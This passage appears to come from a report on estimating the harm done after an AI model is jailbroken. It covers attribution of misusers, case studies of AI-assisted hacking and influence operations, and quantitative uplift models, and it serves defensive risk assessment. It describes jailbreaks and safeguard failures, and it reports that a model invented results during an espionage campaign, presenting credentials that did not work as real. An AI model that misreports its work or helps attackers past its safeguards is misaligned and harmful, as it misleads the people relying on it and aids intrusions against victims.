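The probability that the jailbroken model was necessary for the success is between 37.5% (0.03 ÷ 0.08) and 100% (0.08 ÷ 0.08).

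A hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks like this one shows where the range comes from. With the jailbroken model 80 would succeed, and without it 50 would. If the model never hinders anyone, the 80 include all 50 that would have succeeded anyway. The other 30, exactly 37.5% of the 80 successful attacks, needed the model.

But suppose the model gives bad advice, and 20 of the 50 attackers who would have succeeded without it fail as a result. Then only 30 of the 80 successes would have happened anyway. The other 50 depended on the model, so the probability of necessity is 62.5%. In the extreme case, all 50 fail because of the model and 80 others succeed because of it, so the probability of necessity is 100%. The uplift is 3 points in each case because it counts only the net change.

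Tian and Pearl use the term "monotonicity" for the assumption that the model never hinders anyone. This assumption is doubtful for AI models because they sometimes give wrong answers with great confidence. In at least one domain of the Amazon study, the model significantly improved plans in one condition and significantly worsened them in the other. Without monotonicity, the assessor should say "at least 37.5%".

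Courts have often treated a cause as more likely than not to be responsible if it at least doubles the risk, since PN is then at least 50%. Here the risk is only 1.6 times as high, so PN could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%. Falling short of the doubling threshold therefore doesn't show that the attack would probably have succeeded anyway.

Both the bounds and the exact figure also assume exogeneity, meaning that the attackers who used the jailbroken model would have been as likely to succeed without it as those who didn't use it. Random assignment ensures this in a trial, apart from chance differences, but real attackers choose their own tools. Suppose the 5% comes from observing attackers who didn't use the jailbreak, and those who did were more skilled and would have succeeded 6% of the time without it. If the model never hinders anyone, the probability of necessity for the users is then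 (8 − 6) ÷ 8, or 25%.

Self-selection can also push the figure up. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug in an experiment died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who weren't given it. The simple formula gives 12.5% as the probability that the drug was necessary for a death. Adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises this to 100%, because the records imply that patients who would have died anyway avoided it. Similarly, attackers who already had a working method might not bother with a jailbreak, so the people who used one would be those who most needed it.

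The lower bound depends heavily on the baseline. If the attacker would otherwise have had only a search engine, the lower bound would be 87.5%. If they could have used another developer's model with the same chance of success, it would be zero. Small errors in p₀ matter too. If the assessor can say only that p₀ was between 3% and 7%, the lower bound is between 12.5% and 62.5%, and the assessment should give that range.

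Evidence about the particular attack can improve the estimate more than refining these averages would. If the logs show that the attacker had been stuck on one step for months and got past it an hour after the model's answer, the right comparison is with attackers stuck at the same step, whose chance of success without the model may be close to zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how even partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation.

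Many attacks can also succeed to different degrees. For example, an intruder might have taken over one server without the model but the whole network with it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ranked outcomes like these, so an assessor could estimate the probability that the attack would have been less serious without the model.

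### If the same help was available elsewhere

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws, and the basic reasoning is sound. If an attacker had an equally good substitute and would have used it, taking away the jailbroken model would have changed nothing. Attackers may even prefer an open-weight substitute, because the developer gets no record of its use and open-weight models refused little in UK AISI's tests. On this view, withdrawing a frontier model over help that anyone can get elsewhere harms legitimate users without protecting anyone.

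The argument is weaker for attackers who would not have made the effort otherwise. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each simulated attack, perhaps by giving them enough basic skill and motivation to continue. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of effect in a risk model. It combines a novice's estimated chance of success for each amount of time spent with how long novices are willing to keep trying. Uplift is the total risk with the AI model minus the total risk without it.

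For example, suppose an attack takes six months with public sources and three with a jailbroken model. If 50 people would persist for six months and 200 would persist for three, the model quadruples the number who would finish. The extra 150 could have found the same information elsewhere, but they would have given up first.

A jailbroken model can increase the damage by letting attackers carry out more attacks, even if it does not improve any single attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates the effect of AI separately on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. For example, if a gang has a 1% chance of breaking into any given company and can attack 20 companies a month by hand, it has an 18% chance of at least one success that month. If a jailbroken model lets it attack 200 a month at the same success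 rate, the chance rises to 87%. The uplift per attack is zero, but most of the victims would not have been attacked without the model.

A jailbroken model may also help skilled groups operate at a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of expert labour has limited large cyber operations, and that AI agents will relieve it.

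Neither point defeats the substitution argument if an open-weight model is just as convenient and can run just as many attacks. But the comparison then has to cover the whole operation, and a substitute that can answer each question separately may still fail to combine the steps. Attackers build software to chain the stages of an attack together, and Anthropic expects this software to become a better sign of a high-risk attacker than the techniques attackers ask about. The difference between models can be large. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable frontier models completed it in six and seven.

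If somebody had used Fable 5 to run an intrusion from start to finish, investigators would have to give the substitute the same target and see how far it got. A comparison on separate flaws, like Anthropic's, would not show whether the substitute could carry out the whole intrusion.

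## Who used the jailbreak, and what did they do with it?

The same answer from a jailbroken model can help a novice and an intelligence service to very different degrees, because they have different skills and goals. Estimating the damage therefore requires attribution, which means judging which account, person, group or state was behind the activity. The assessor also has to trace what the attacker did with the answers, often on computers the developer cannot see.

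### From an account to a sponsoring state

Attribution has four levels, each with its own evidence and its own ways of going wrong.

| Level | Question | Useful evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Which login or key sent the requests? | The developer's records | A thief may be using a customer's key |
| Operator | Which person or team controlled the account? | Payments, network addresses, devices, working hours, language, personal details in the conversations | Stolen cards, rented servers in other countries |
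| Organisation | Which gang, company or agency did the operator work for? | Reused servers and code, overlap with the methods and targets of known groups | Groups copy, share and sell their tools |
| Sponsoring state | Did a government order or pay for the work? | Choice of targets, intercepted messages, informants, money trails | Sympathisers may serve a state's interests without orders |

Investigators can identify who ran an account and still know almost nothing about who paid for or directed the work. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account and then to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It could not establish which customers had paid for the articles, and found no evidence that a government was involved. In another case, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a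 political party. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work, although an investigator who judged by who benefited would have blamed the party.

Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the relevant type of attribution depends on the decision. A developer can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but a government considering sanctions needs to know which state was responsible. To estimate damage, an assessor usually needs to know what kind of attacker it was, including their skills and aims, but can often manage without a name.

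### What the clues are worth

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes the clues that investigators use after a network intrusion, most of which also apply to a jailbreak. One clue is the attackers' working hours. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, part of the evidence was that the hackers' control servers were active on weekdays during Shanghai business hours, except at lunchtime. Another clue is language, including slang and the settings of the computer on which somebody wrote a program. Both clues are fairly easy to fake.

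Code and servers are better evidence of who carried out an attack if they are rare. A tool that anyone can download is very little help in identifying who used it. Investigators were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available.

The most convincing published evidence tends to come from attackers' mistakes. For example, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to trace a hacker's nickname to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online albums matched a Chinese army building in Shanghai, which connected him to an organisation.

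People tell AI models about themselves, so a model's logs give investigators a kind of evidence that they rarely have in intrusion cases. Anthropic reported that three Iranian propaganda operations used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation with the model. The company also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing students at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

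AI also makes some older clues less useful. A model can write fluent French for a Russian speaker, so clumsy grammar gives fewer people away. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since lone individuals now run campaigns that until recently required a skilled team.

A developer can make substantial progress in identifying the account and the operator, but seldom has the evidence to identify a sponsoring state. In the late 1990s, US investigators had plenty of forensic data on Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Defense Department and other agencies. According to Rid and Buchanan, the investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government only after adding evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspected buildings.

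### How sure is the attribution?

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Investigators try to reduce uncertainty at three levels: technical (how the attack worked), operational (what kind of attacker planned it), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Certainty usually falls from each level to the next. More technical detail may not help with the later questions, because the code used in a break-in rarely reveals a motive.

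One recommendation is that anyone who announces an attribution use standard words for probability. US intelligence agencies have had a list of such words since at least 2015, in *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. The directive has two sets of terms, and analysts may use either but should avoid mixing them.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
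|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A damage assessment that also labels its claims confirmed, probable or possible should use the first set of terms. Otherwise "probable" could mean either that investigators inferred a claim from records or that the claim has a 55–80% chance of being true.

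ICD 203 separates likelihood, the chance that a statement is true, from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An assessor might write: "A foreign intelligence service likely controlled this account. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a single server." Under the directive, "likely" means a 55–80% chance, and the second sentence shows that one new piece of evidence could change that estimate a lot. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so the explanation after "because" is the most useful part of the confidence statement.

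Anthropic doesn't have to follow the directive, and much of its wording is hard to translate into the directive's terms. It describes its attribution of one Russian operation as "consistent with" public reporting on a known group, which means the evidence fits that group but might fit others too. It also expresses "high confidence" that certain users passed Claude's output to Russian state media, but doesn't give a likelihood. A government that wanted to rely on these findings would have to ask what probability Anthropic had in mind.

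ICD 203 also requires analysts to consider plausible alternative explanations, and the Hunan group's work has several. Anthropic calls it espionage, and the group did collect military and policy material that an intelligence service would want. But at least two members were undergraduates, and Anthropic says all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims in China, which would be odd for a Chinese spy service. The members might have been state contractors, freelance thieves or students building a portfolio. The stolen material would have gone to different customers in each case, so the amount of damage would differ too.

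### False flags, stolen keys and testers

A false flag is an attempt to make an operation look like somebody else's work. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, notes that the aim may be just to make the public doubt the attribution, so that politicians find it harder to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the operators who used a jailbreak belong to a particular state group, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 19. One operator keeps the group's usual working hours, as do 80% of the group's members and 20% of other operators. Members are four times as likely to keep these hours, so the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Even a modest amount of imitation by other operators would noticeably weaken this clue.

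The operator also uses a server from one of the group's earlier attacks. If 30% of members reuse such servers and only 2% of other operators use them, the odds rise fifteenfold, to 60 to 19. That is a probability of 76%, or "likely" in the terms of ICD 203. But if impostors use these servers deliberately, so that 10% of other operators appear on them, the odds only triple, to 12 to 19, which is a probability of 39%, or "unlikely". Even that may be too high, because the calculation treats the two clues as independent, and an impostor who used the group's server would probably also copy the group's active hours.

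A stolen key creates a false trail even if the attacker doesn't pretend to be someone else. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic reports that the attacker's software rotated between the keys to blend in with their legitimate owners' traffic. An investigator who looked only at which accounts were used would have suspected the keys' owners.

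People who test a model's safeguards are also easy to mistake for attackers. They send forbidden requests, try hundreds of variations and move between dangerous subjects, and some are very skilled. Counting them as attackers inflates the damage estimate, especially if the assessor takes their skill as a sign of a state group. Some differences may help tell them apart. Testers often reuse questions from published benchmarks, work on software with known or planted flaws, and report what they find. An attacker is more likely to keep returning to one real target.

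A user's own explanation is weak evidence of what they were doing. Anthropic reports that the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Even a real record of security work can be misleading. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, from two companies it had broken into and extorted. Investigators should therefore check with the organisation that supposedly commissioned a test and with the owner of the system under attack. Developers could make this easier by asking outside testers to register their accounts in advance.

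### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic attributed this campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's full report states this as fact, without a confidence level, although the company expressed high confidence in its shorter announcement. The report doesn't link the operators to a known hacking group or a Chinese agency, or explain what evidence pointed to China.

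The report also lacks indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Security researchers criticised the omission when the report came out. Without indicators, a company that suspected it was one of the roughly 30 targets could check only by asking Anthropic.

The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic doesn't name or quote the victims of the handful of successful intrusions, or describe how it validated the breaches. It did share information with affected organisations, so some of them may have confirmed the intrusions privately. Anthropic is the only public source for the number of targets and the number of breaches.

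Claude invented some of its results. It reported obtaining passwords and keys that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. An assessor who counted the successes reported in the conversations would have overstated the damage. The most reliable way to correct the count would be to use the victims' own records of who logged in and what left the network.

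Anthropic's logs provide better support for its best-known figure, that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, faster than people could type them. But the figure measures how the attackers divided the work between AI and people, so it is weak evidence about harm or uplift. The attackers relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, which another model might also have been able to run.

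The harm may also have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had given other teams their access to victims' networks for longer-term work. The bans would not have removed those teams from the networks, and Claude's logs would not show what they did next.

### From output to harm in the September 2026 report

The misuse in Anthropic's September report involved older or smaller models than Fable 5, except for one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. The level of detail varies from case to case, as four of the hacking cases show.

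| Operation | Attribution | Organisations targeted | Breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight organisations, and other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, likely living in Changsha | About 50 | At least three |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total | Several, including a software provider whose breach exposed about 200 of its customers |
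| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

Success rates calculated from these figures, such as 14 out of 42 for the hacktivist, aren't a reliable guide to attackers in general, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and says they aren't typical. Also, "targeted" can mean anything from appearing in a plan to suffering a live attack.

The report contains at least three grades of evidence for harm. The strongest is outside confirmation, such as the account Microsoft published in July 2026 of the technique that the Russian group used against guests on hotel wireless networks. The evidence for that technique therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The second grade is Anthropic's own account of thefts it says it observed, such as the copying of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. That account could be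 very reliable if the stolen data passed through the model, but the victim would still know better whether the records were genuine and current.

Attackers' boasts are the weakest evidence. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If true, this could be more dangerous than most data theft. But extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, so the claim should stay in the "possible" tier until the company has checked it.

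The influence operations show how to trace an output to its use. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched text from Claude exactly, so the Russian outlet almost certainly published the model's work. Another matching post, on Telegram, had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' material had passed through Claude, and a state broadcaster with its own staff would have published something without Claude.

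A large output may also have little effect. The network run by LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted hardly any real readers. Anthropic can see such operations while their organisers are preparing them, but once the material is published, it has to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms.

Unlike the 2025 report, this one lists server addresses, web domains and other indicators for many of its cases. Other companies can use these to confirm that an attack took place, but not to check how many victims there were, who was behind it or how much Claude contributed. The National (2026) quotes an X user who responded to the report by complaining that Anthropic keeps publishing claims nobody can verify. The indicators make that complaint partly out of date.

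### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show what a typical misuser does. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over one year. It summarises each account's activity and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

Most of these accounts were used to prepare for attacks. Two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The number of banned accounts would therefore be a very poor estimate of the number of break-ins.

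Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The score adds its components together, so an account can score highly without a known victim, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but its rise is not evidence that harm rose by the same amount.

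The study helps with attribution. The users' technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28), as was the number of techniques they used (0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users used more. It stood out because it had software for chaining the stages of an attack. An assessor who looked for state groups among the users with the most techniques could easily have missed it.

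All of this comes from Anthropic's data. The researchers chose accounts that the company had already caught and that had enough detail to classify, so the sample excludes users who avoided detection. Finding out how many of the 832 accounts harmed anyone would require victims' records.

### The theft of Mexican government data

Much of the public evidence on the Mexican case comes from outside the AI developers. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports research by Gambit Security, an Israeli company, which found that an unknown person had used Claude to find flaws in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and automate data theft. Gambit said the intruder took 150 gigabytes, including voter records, government employees' passwords and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

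In February 2026, Gambit described activity that began in December and lasted about a month. In its full report in April, it said the intrusion had continued until mid-February and affected nine government organisations, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit had delayed the full report to give the victims more time to respond. It based its findings on forensic material it had recovered, which showed that the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude.

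This is good evidence that AI played a substantial part, but the size of the loss is less certain. The figures come from Gambit, and Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports the breach as an allegation, naming the tax authority, the electoral institute and three state governments among those affected. An assessor could confirm each body's loss only after that body had compared the recovered files with its own databases and access records.

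The largest figure, 195 million taxpayer records, cannot mean 195 million living individuals, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. Mexico Business News reports that the records cover "individuals and entities", which would include companies. Some records may also be old or duplicated.

Gambit attributed the attack to a single operator but could not name them, so much of the future damage remains uncertain. A thief who wanted to prove a point might do nothing more with the data, while a criminal could sell it to fraudsters and a foreign intelligence service could use it for years to find and pressure officials.

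### How the mix of attackers changes the estimate

When investigators cannot identify everyone who used a jailbreak, they can estimate what share of the users belonged to each type. The expected damage per attacker is then the sum, over all types, of:

share of attackers × uplift × damage per successful attack

Suppose 70% of attackers are novices, 25% are skilled criminals and 5% are state groups, and each makes one attempt. Novices gain the most from the model, but a successful state attack does a hundred times as much damage as a successful novice attack.

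| Type | Share | Uplift | Damage per success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 0.04 | 1 unit | 0.028 |
| Skilled criminals | 25% | 0.008 | 10 units | 0.020 |
| State groups | 5% | 0.01 | 100 units | 0.050 |
| All attackers | 100% | | | 0.098 |

State groups make up 5% of attackers but account for about half of the expected damage. Suppose the investigators were wrong about some users, and ten of the 70 percentage points they assigned to novices belong to state groups. The contributions become 0.024, 0.020 and 0.150, for a total of 0.194. This change alone almost doubles the estimate.

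The assessor would have to raise the novices' uplift from 0.04 to about 0.18 to get the same increase. In this example, a ten-point error in attribution matters as much as a more than fourfold error in measuring how much the model helps novices. An attribution error of this size is plausible if skill is a poor guide to who somebody is.

An assessor should keep the probabilities rather than assign each operator to the most likely type. On these figures, the expected damage from one skilled criminal is 0.08 units (0.008 × 10), and from one state group it is 1 unit (0.01 × 100). If an operator is 80% likely to be a criminal and 20% likely to be a state group, the expected damage is 0.264 units (0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1). Recording the operator as a criminal would cut the estimate by more than two thirds, to 0.08 units, even though that label is very probably correct.

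## How is the evidence combined into one estimate?

By this stage investigators have rough figures for how many people used the jailbreak, how good the answers were, what else the attackers could have used and what kind of attackers they were. A model in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues multiplies figures like these together. They designed it to help a developer judge whether its safeguards keep the risk from novices acceptably low, but with some changes it can also estimate damage after a jailbreak.

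### The uplift model

Risk in this model equals the number of attempts, times the damage per successful attempt, times the average chance of success. An attacker's chance grows with the time spent, so the average has to cover everyone from those who give up after a few weeks to those who persist for months. Without the AI model, the risk is:

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p₀(t) is the chance of success after time t. The risk with the AI model and its safeguards in place, R₂, has the same formula with a different success curve, p₂(t). The uplift is the difference:

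U = R₂ − R₀

The printed equation for R₀ mistakenly uses p₁(t), the success curve for an AI model without safeguards. The paper defines R₀ as the risk when nobody has the AI model, so the equation should use p₀(t). As printed, the uplift would be the risk from a guarded model minus the risk from an unguarded one, which could never be above zero.

To find p₂(t), the developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and fulfil a set of harmful requests. It records how long they take and adds time whenever a tester would have lost an account. If E(r) is the time lost on r requests, and Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, then:

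p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose a novice needs 90 requests and makes one a day. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice's chance of success after 180 days is the same as it would have been after 90 days with a model without safeguards. Many novices will have given up by day 180.

The table works through an invented case with 100 attempts.

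| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without the AI model | Success with safeguards working | Success with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected successes | | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.35 |

With its safeguards working, the AI model adds 0.14 successes. A universal jailbreak eliminates almost all of the lost time, so the last column applies and the AI model adds 1.21 successes.

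The uplift model makes six assumptions:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
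6. They want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The second and third look especially weak after a jailbreak, because a public jailbreak may prompt many people to start at once, and people who share a technique may also share what they learn. The estimation model also leaves out skilled attackers, who may account for much of the damage.

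### Three months from jailbreak to danger

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. Novices already partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster rate the unguarded model allows. Over many runs, the annual risk rose quickly after the jailbreak and then levelled off. It passed the acceptable threshold three months after the jailbreak, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time.

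The parameters behind the three months are illustrative, and the paper calls the uplift model a "toy model". The simulation also assumes that a jailbroken model works as well as an unguarded one, that a novice's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the AI model available, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people start an attempt. The first assumption is roughly right for the strongest known attacks on recent models, but the last is doubtful once a jailbreak is public.

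In this simulation, harm lags behind the jailbreak because attack attempts take months, so an assessor who finds no attacks in the first few weeks has learned very little about how many are coming. The lag would be much shorter for an attack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would then be too slow.

### From forecasting to looking back

A developer making a forecast must assume how many people will try to misuse its model. After a jailbreak, the assessor can replace that assumption with the number of users found in the logs, plus an estimate of how many were missed. The logs may also show how long each user spent getting past the safeguards, and those times can replace the testers' times. p₀(t) should describe the baseline at the time, including whatever the guarded model would have answered anyway.

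The estimate covers the exposure window instead of a full year, but it should include attempts already under way when the window opens as well as those that start during it. In the invented case, attackers spend 2.3 months on an attempt on average. If 100 start each year, about 19 attempts are under way on any given day, and only about one more would start during a three-day window. Counting only new attempts would therefore miss about 19 of the 20 that could have used the jailbreak.

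Attackers can keep using the model's answers after the jailbreak window closes, so the calculation should limit only the period in which they could get help and allow for attacks well after it ends.

### Answers that outlast the jailbreak

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody can roll back dangerous capabilities or malware once they are online, and the same is true of a model's answers. The later harm an answer can do depends on how long it stays useful and how many people receive it. Details of a software flaw lose most of their value once the owners of affected systems fix it, whereas advice on a laboratory procedure could remain useful for years.

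If each person who holds an answer passes it to m others on average, and m is below 1, the number of holders eventually reaches the original number divided by 1 − m. At m = 0.5 the number doubles, and at m = 0.8 it grows fivefold. If m is 1 or more, as it may be after a public post, the formula gives no limit. The spread then stops only when people lose interest or everyone who wants the answer has it.

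Later recipients may have newer open-weight models to turn to, which lowers their uplift, so the assessor should calculate it separately.

### A worked estimate

The full model needs success curves that an assessor will rarely have. A simpler version, which assumes one attempt per attacker, is:

extra successful attacks = users × share with serious intent × uplift

All the figures in this example are invented. The low estimate uses the 58 accounts found in the earlier example, and the central estimate uses the capture–recapture total of 97. The high estimate of 300 allows for users whom neither detector could have flagged. The share with serious intent excludes testers, curious users and people who would never have attempted an attack. The central uplift of 0.03 is the gain over the best open-weight model.

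| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 58 | 97 | 300 | 5.2 | 42% |
| Share with serious intent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 18% |
| Uplift | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 5 | 41% |
| Extra successful attacks | 0.12 | 0.29 | 6 | about 50 | |

The central estimate of 0.29 attacks is an average over many cases like this one. If the jailbreak never hinders anyone, that average implies roughly a one in four chance that the jailbreak caused at least one successful attack. Under the low estimate the chance is about 11%, and under the high estimate at least one such attack is almost certain.

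Saved answers add to this estimate. If the original 97 users eventually pass useful answers to another 97 people, a tenth of whom are serious, and the uplift has fallen to 0.01 by then, the later recipients add about 0.10 expected attacks.

The simple formula can badly understate the damage from attackers who make many attempts. In Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the model of cyber risk keeps the number of attempts separate from the chance that each succeeds. The extra successes are then:

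(attempts with AI × success rate with AI) − (attempts without AI × success rate without AI)

Suppose a gang would have made 5 attempts with a 5% success rate, and the jailbroken model lets it make 20 with an 8% success rate. The jailbreak adds 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35 expected successes, which is 45 times the 0.03 the simple formula gives for one attacker. An assessor who finds automated attacks in the logs should use the longer formula for those attackers.

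### Where the fifty-fold spread comes from

The last column of the table shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the low and high estimates. The method comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to divide AI's effect on risk among several factors. When factors multiply, the logarithm of the total change is the sum of the logarithms of the individual changes. For example, the number of users varies by a factor of 5.2 and the high estimate is 52 times the low one, so the number of users contributes ln 5.2 ÷ ln 52, or about 42%, of the gap. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

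Knowing either the number of users or the uplift exactly would reduce the spread from about fifty-fold to about tenfold. Knowing the exact share of users with serious intent would reduce it only to about 26-fold. Evidence about intent is still worth collecting early, because the developer already has the conversations from most of the 58 accounts and only has to read them.

Whether to investigate users or uplift next depends on how much new evidence could realistically narrow each estimate. A small experiment may not narrow the uplift estimate much. Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Customers' records of sessions that the developer didn't store could narrow the estimated number of users much further, if the customers agree to share them. In this example, those records are probably the best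 evidence to pursue next.

Expert estimates also suggest that counts deserve attention. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. AI models playing experts gave narrower ranges than the human experts, so an assessor who uses an AI model to fill in missing inputs may get false precision.

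The high estimate also combines three high inputs. If each input had a 5% chance of being too low, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were too low would be only 1 in 8,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and records the spread of results. If the low and high figures for each input mark its 90% range and the errors are independent, the top of the combined 90% range is only about eleven times the bottom.

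But the errors in the three inputs are probably not independent. If many users escaped both detectors, they were probably more careful than the ones investigators caught, and careful users are more likely to be serious and skilled. All three inputs could then be high together, which would push the range back towards fifty-fold. A simulation that draws each input independently would give too narrow a range.

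### Worst case, central case or confirmed minimum

In this example, the assessor can confirm that 58 accounts misused the model but cannot confirm any successful attack. A report limited to confirmed facts would be hard to dispute, and would help a prosecutor or a company that has to say what it knows. But it would suggest that the jailbreak did no damage, when there is roughly a one in four chance that it caused an attack.

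The worst case errs in the other direction. Governments need a worst-case figure for planning, but they can easily mistake it for an estimate, as happened with the review of everything Snowden might have taken. The figure also needs a limit, because an assessor can always imagine more users. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which are the worst plausible versions of an event after assessors have discarded the extreme ones. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), such a scenario must rest on evidence, such as intelligence reports or past events. Every risk must have one, so that officials don't compare the worst case for one risk with the best case for another.

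Worst-case scenarios can also fail to prompt action. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the reasonable worst case, yet wasted February 2020. The Inquiry has recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

The case for reporting all three figures is that different decisions depend on different ones. Suppose each successful attack costs $10 million. The expected damage is then about $1.2 million on the low estimate, $2.9 million on the central one and $60 million on the high one. Suppose also that each of these measures would prevent all of the damage:

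- Warning likely victims costs $50,000. This is worthwhile even on the low estimate.
- Strengthening the most exposed systems costs $5 million. This is worthwhile on the high estimate but not on the central one.
- Withdrawing the model costs legitimate users $100 million. This is not worthwhile even on the high estimate.

Only the second decision depends on which estimate is right, so better evidence would help most there. If the officials can't wait for it, they have to judge how likely the high estimate is. At a 20% chance, the high estimate alone adds $12 million to the expected damage, which is enough to justify spending $5 million.

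Overstating the damage could lead to an unnecessary withdrawal of the model, or to tighter safeguards that get in the way of people repairing software. Anthropic wants any common standard for jailbreaks to protect such defensive uses as well as prevent misuse. Exaggeration also makes the next warning less credible. If the assessor understates the damage, victims don't look for intruders and exposed systems stay exposed. Understatement is usually harder to undo, because a developer can restore a model within days but nobody can recover stolen data. This justifies early precautions that take little effort, but not presenting the high estimate as the most likely one.

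### Why an average can mislead

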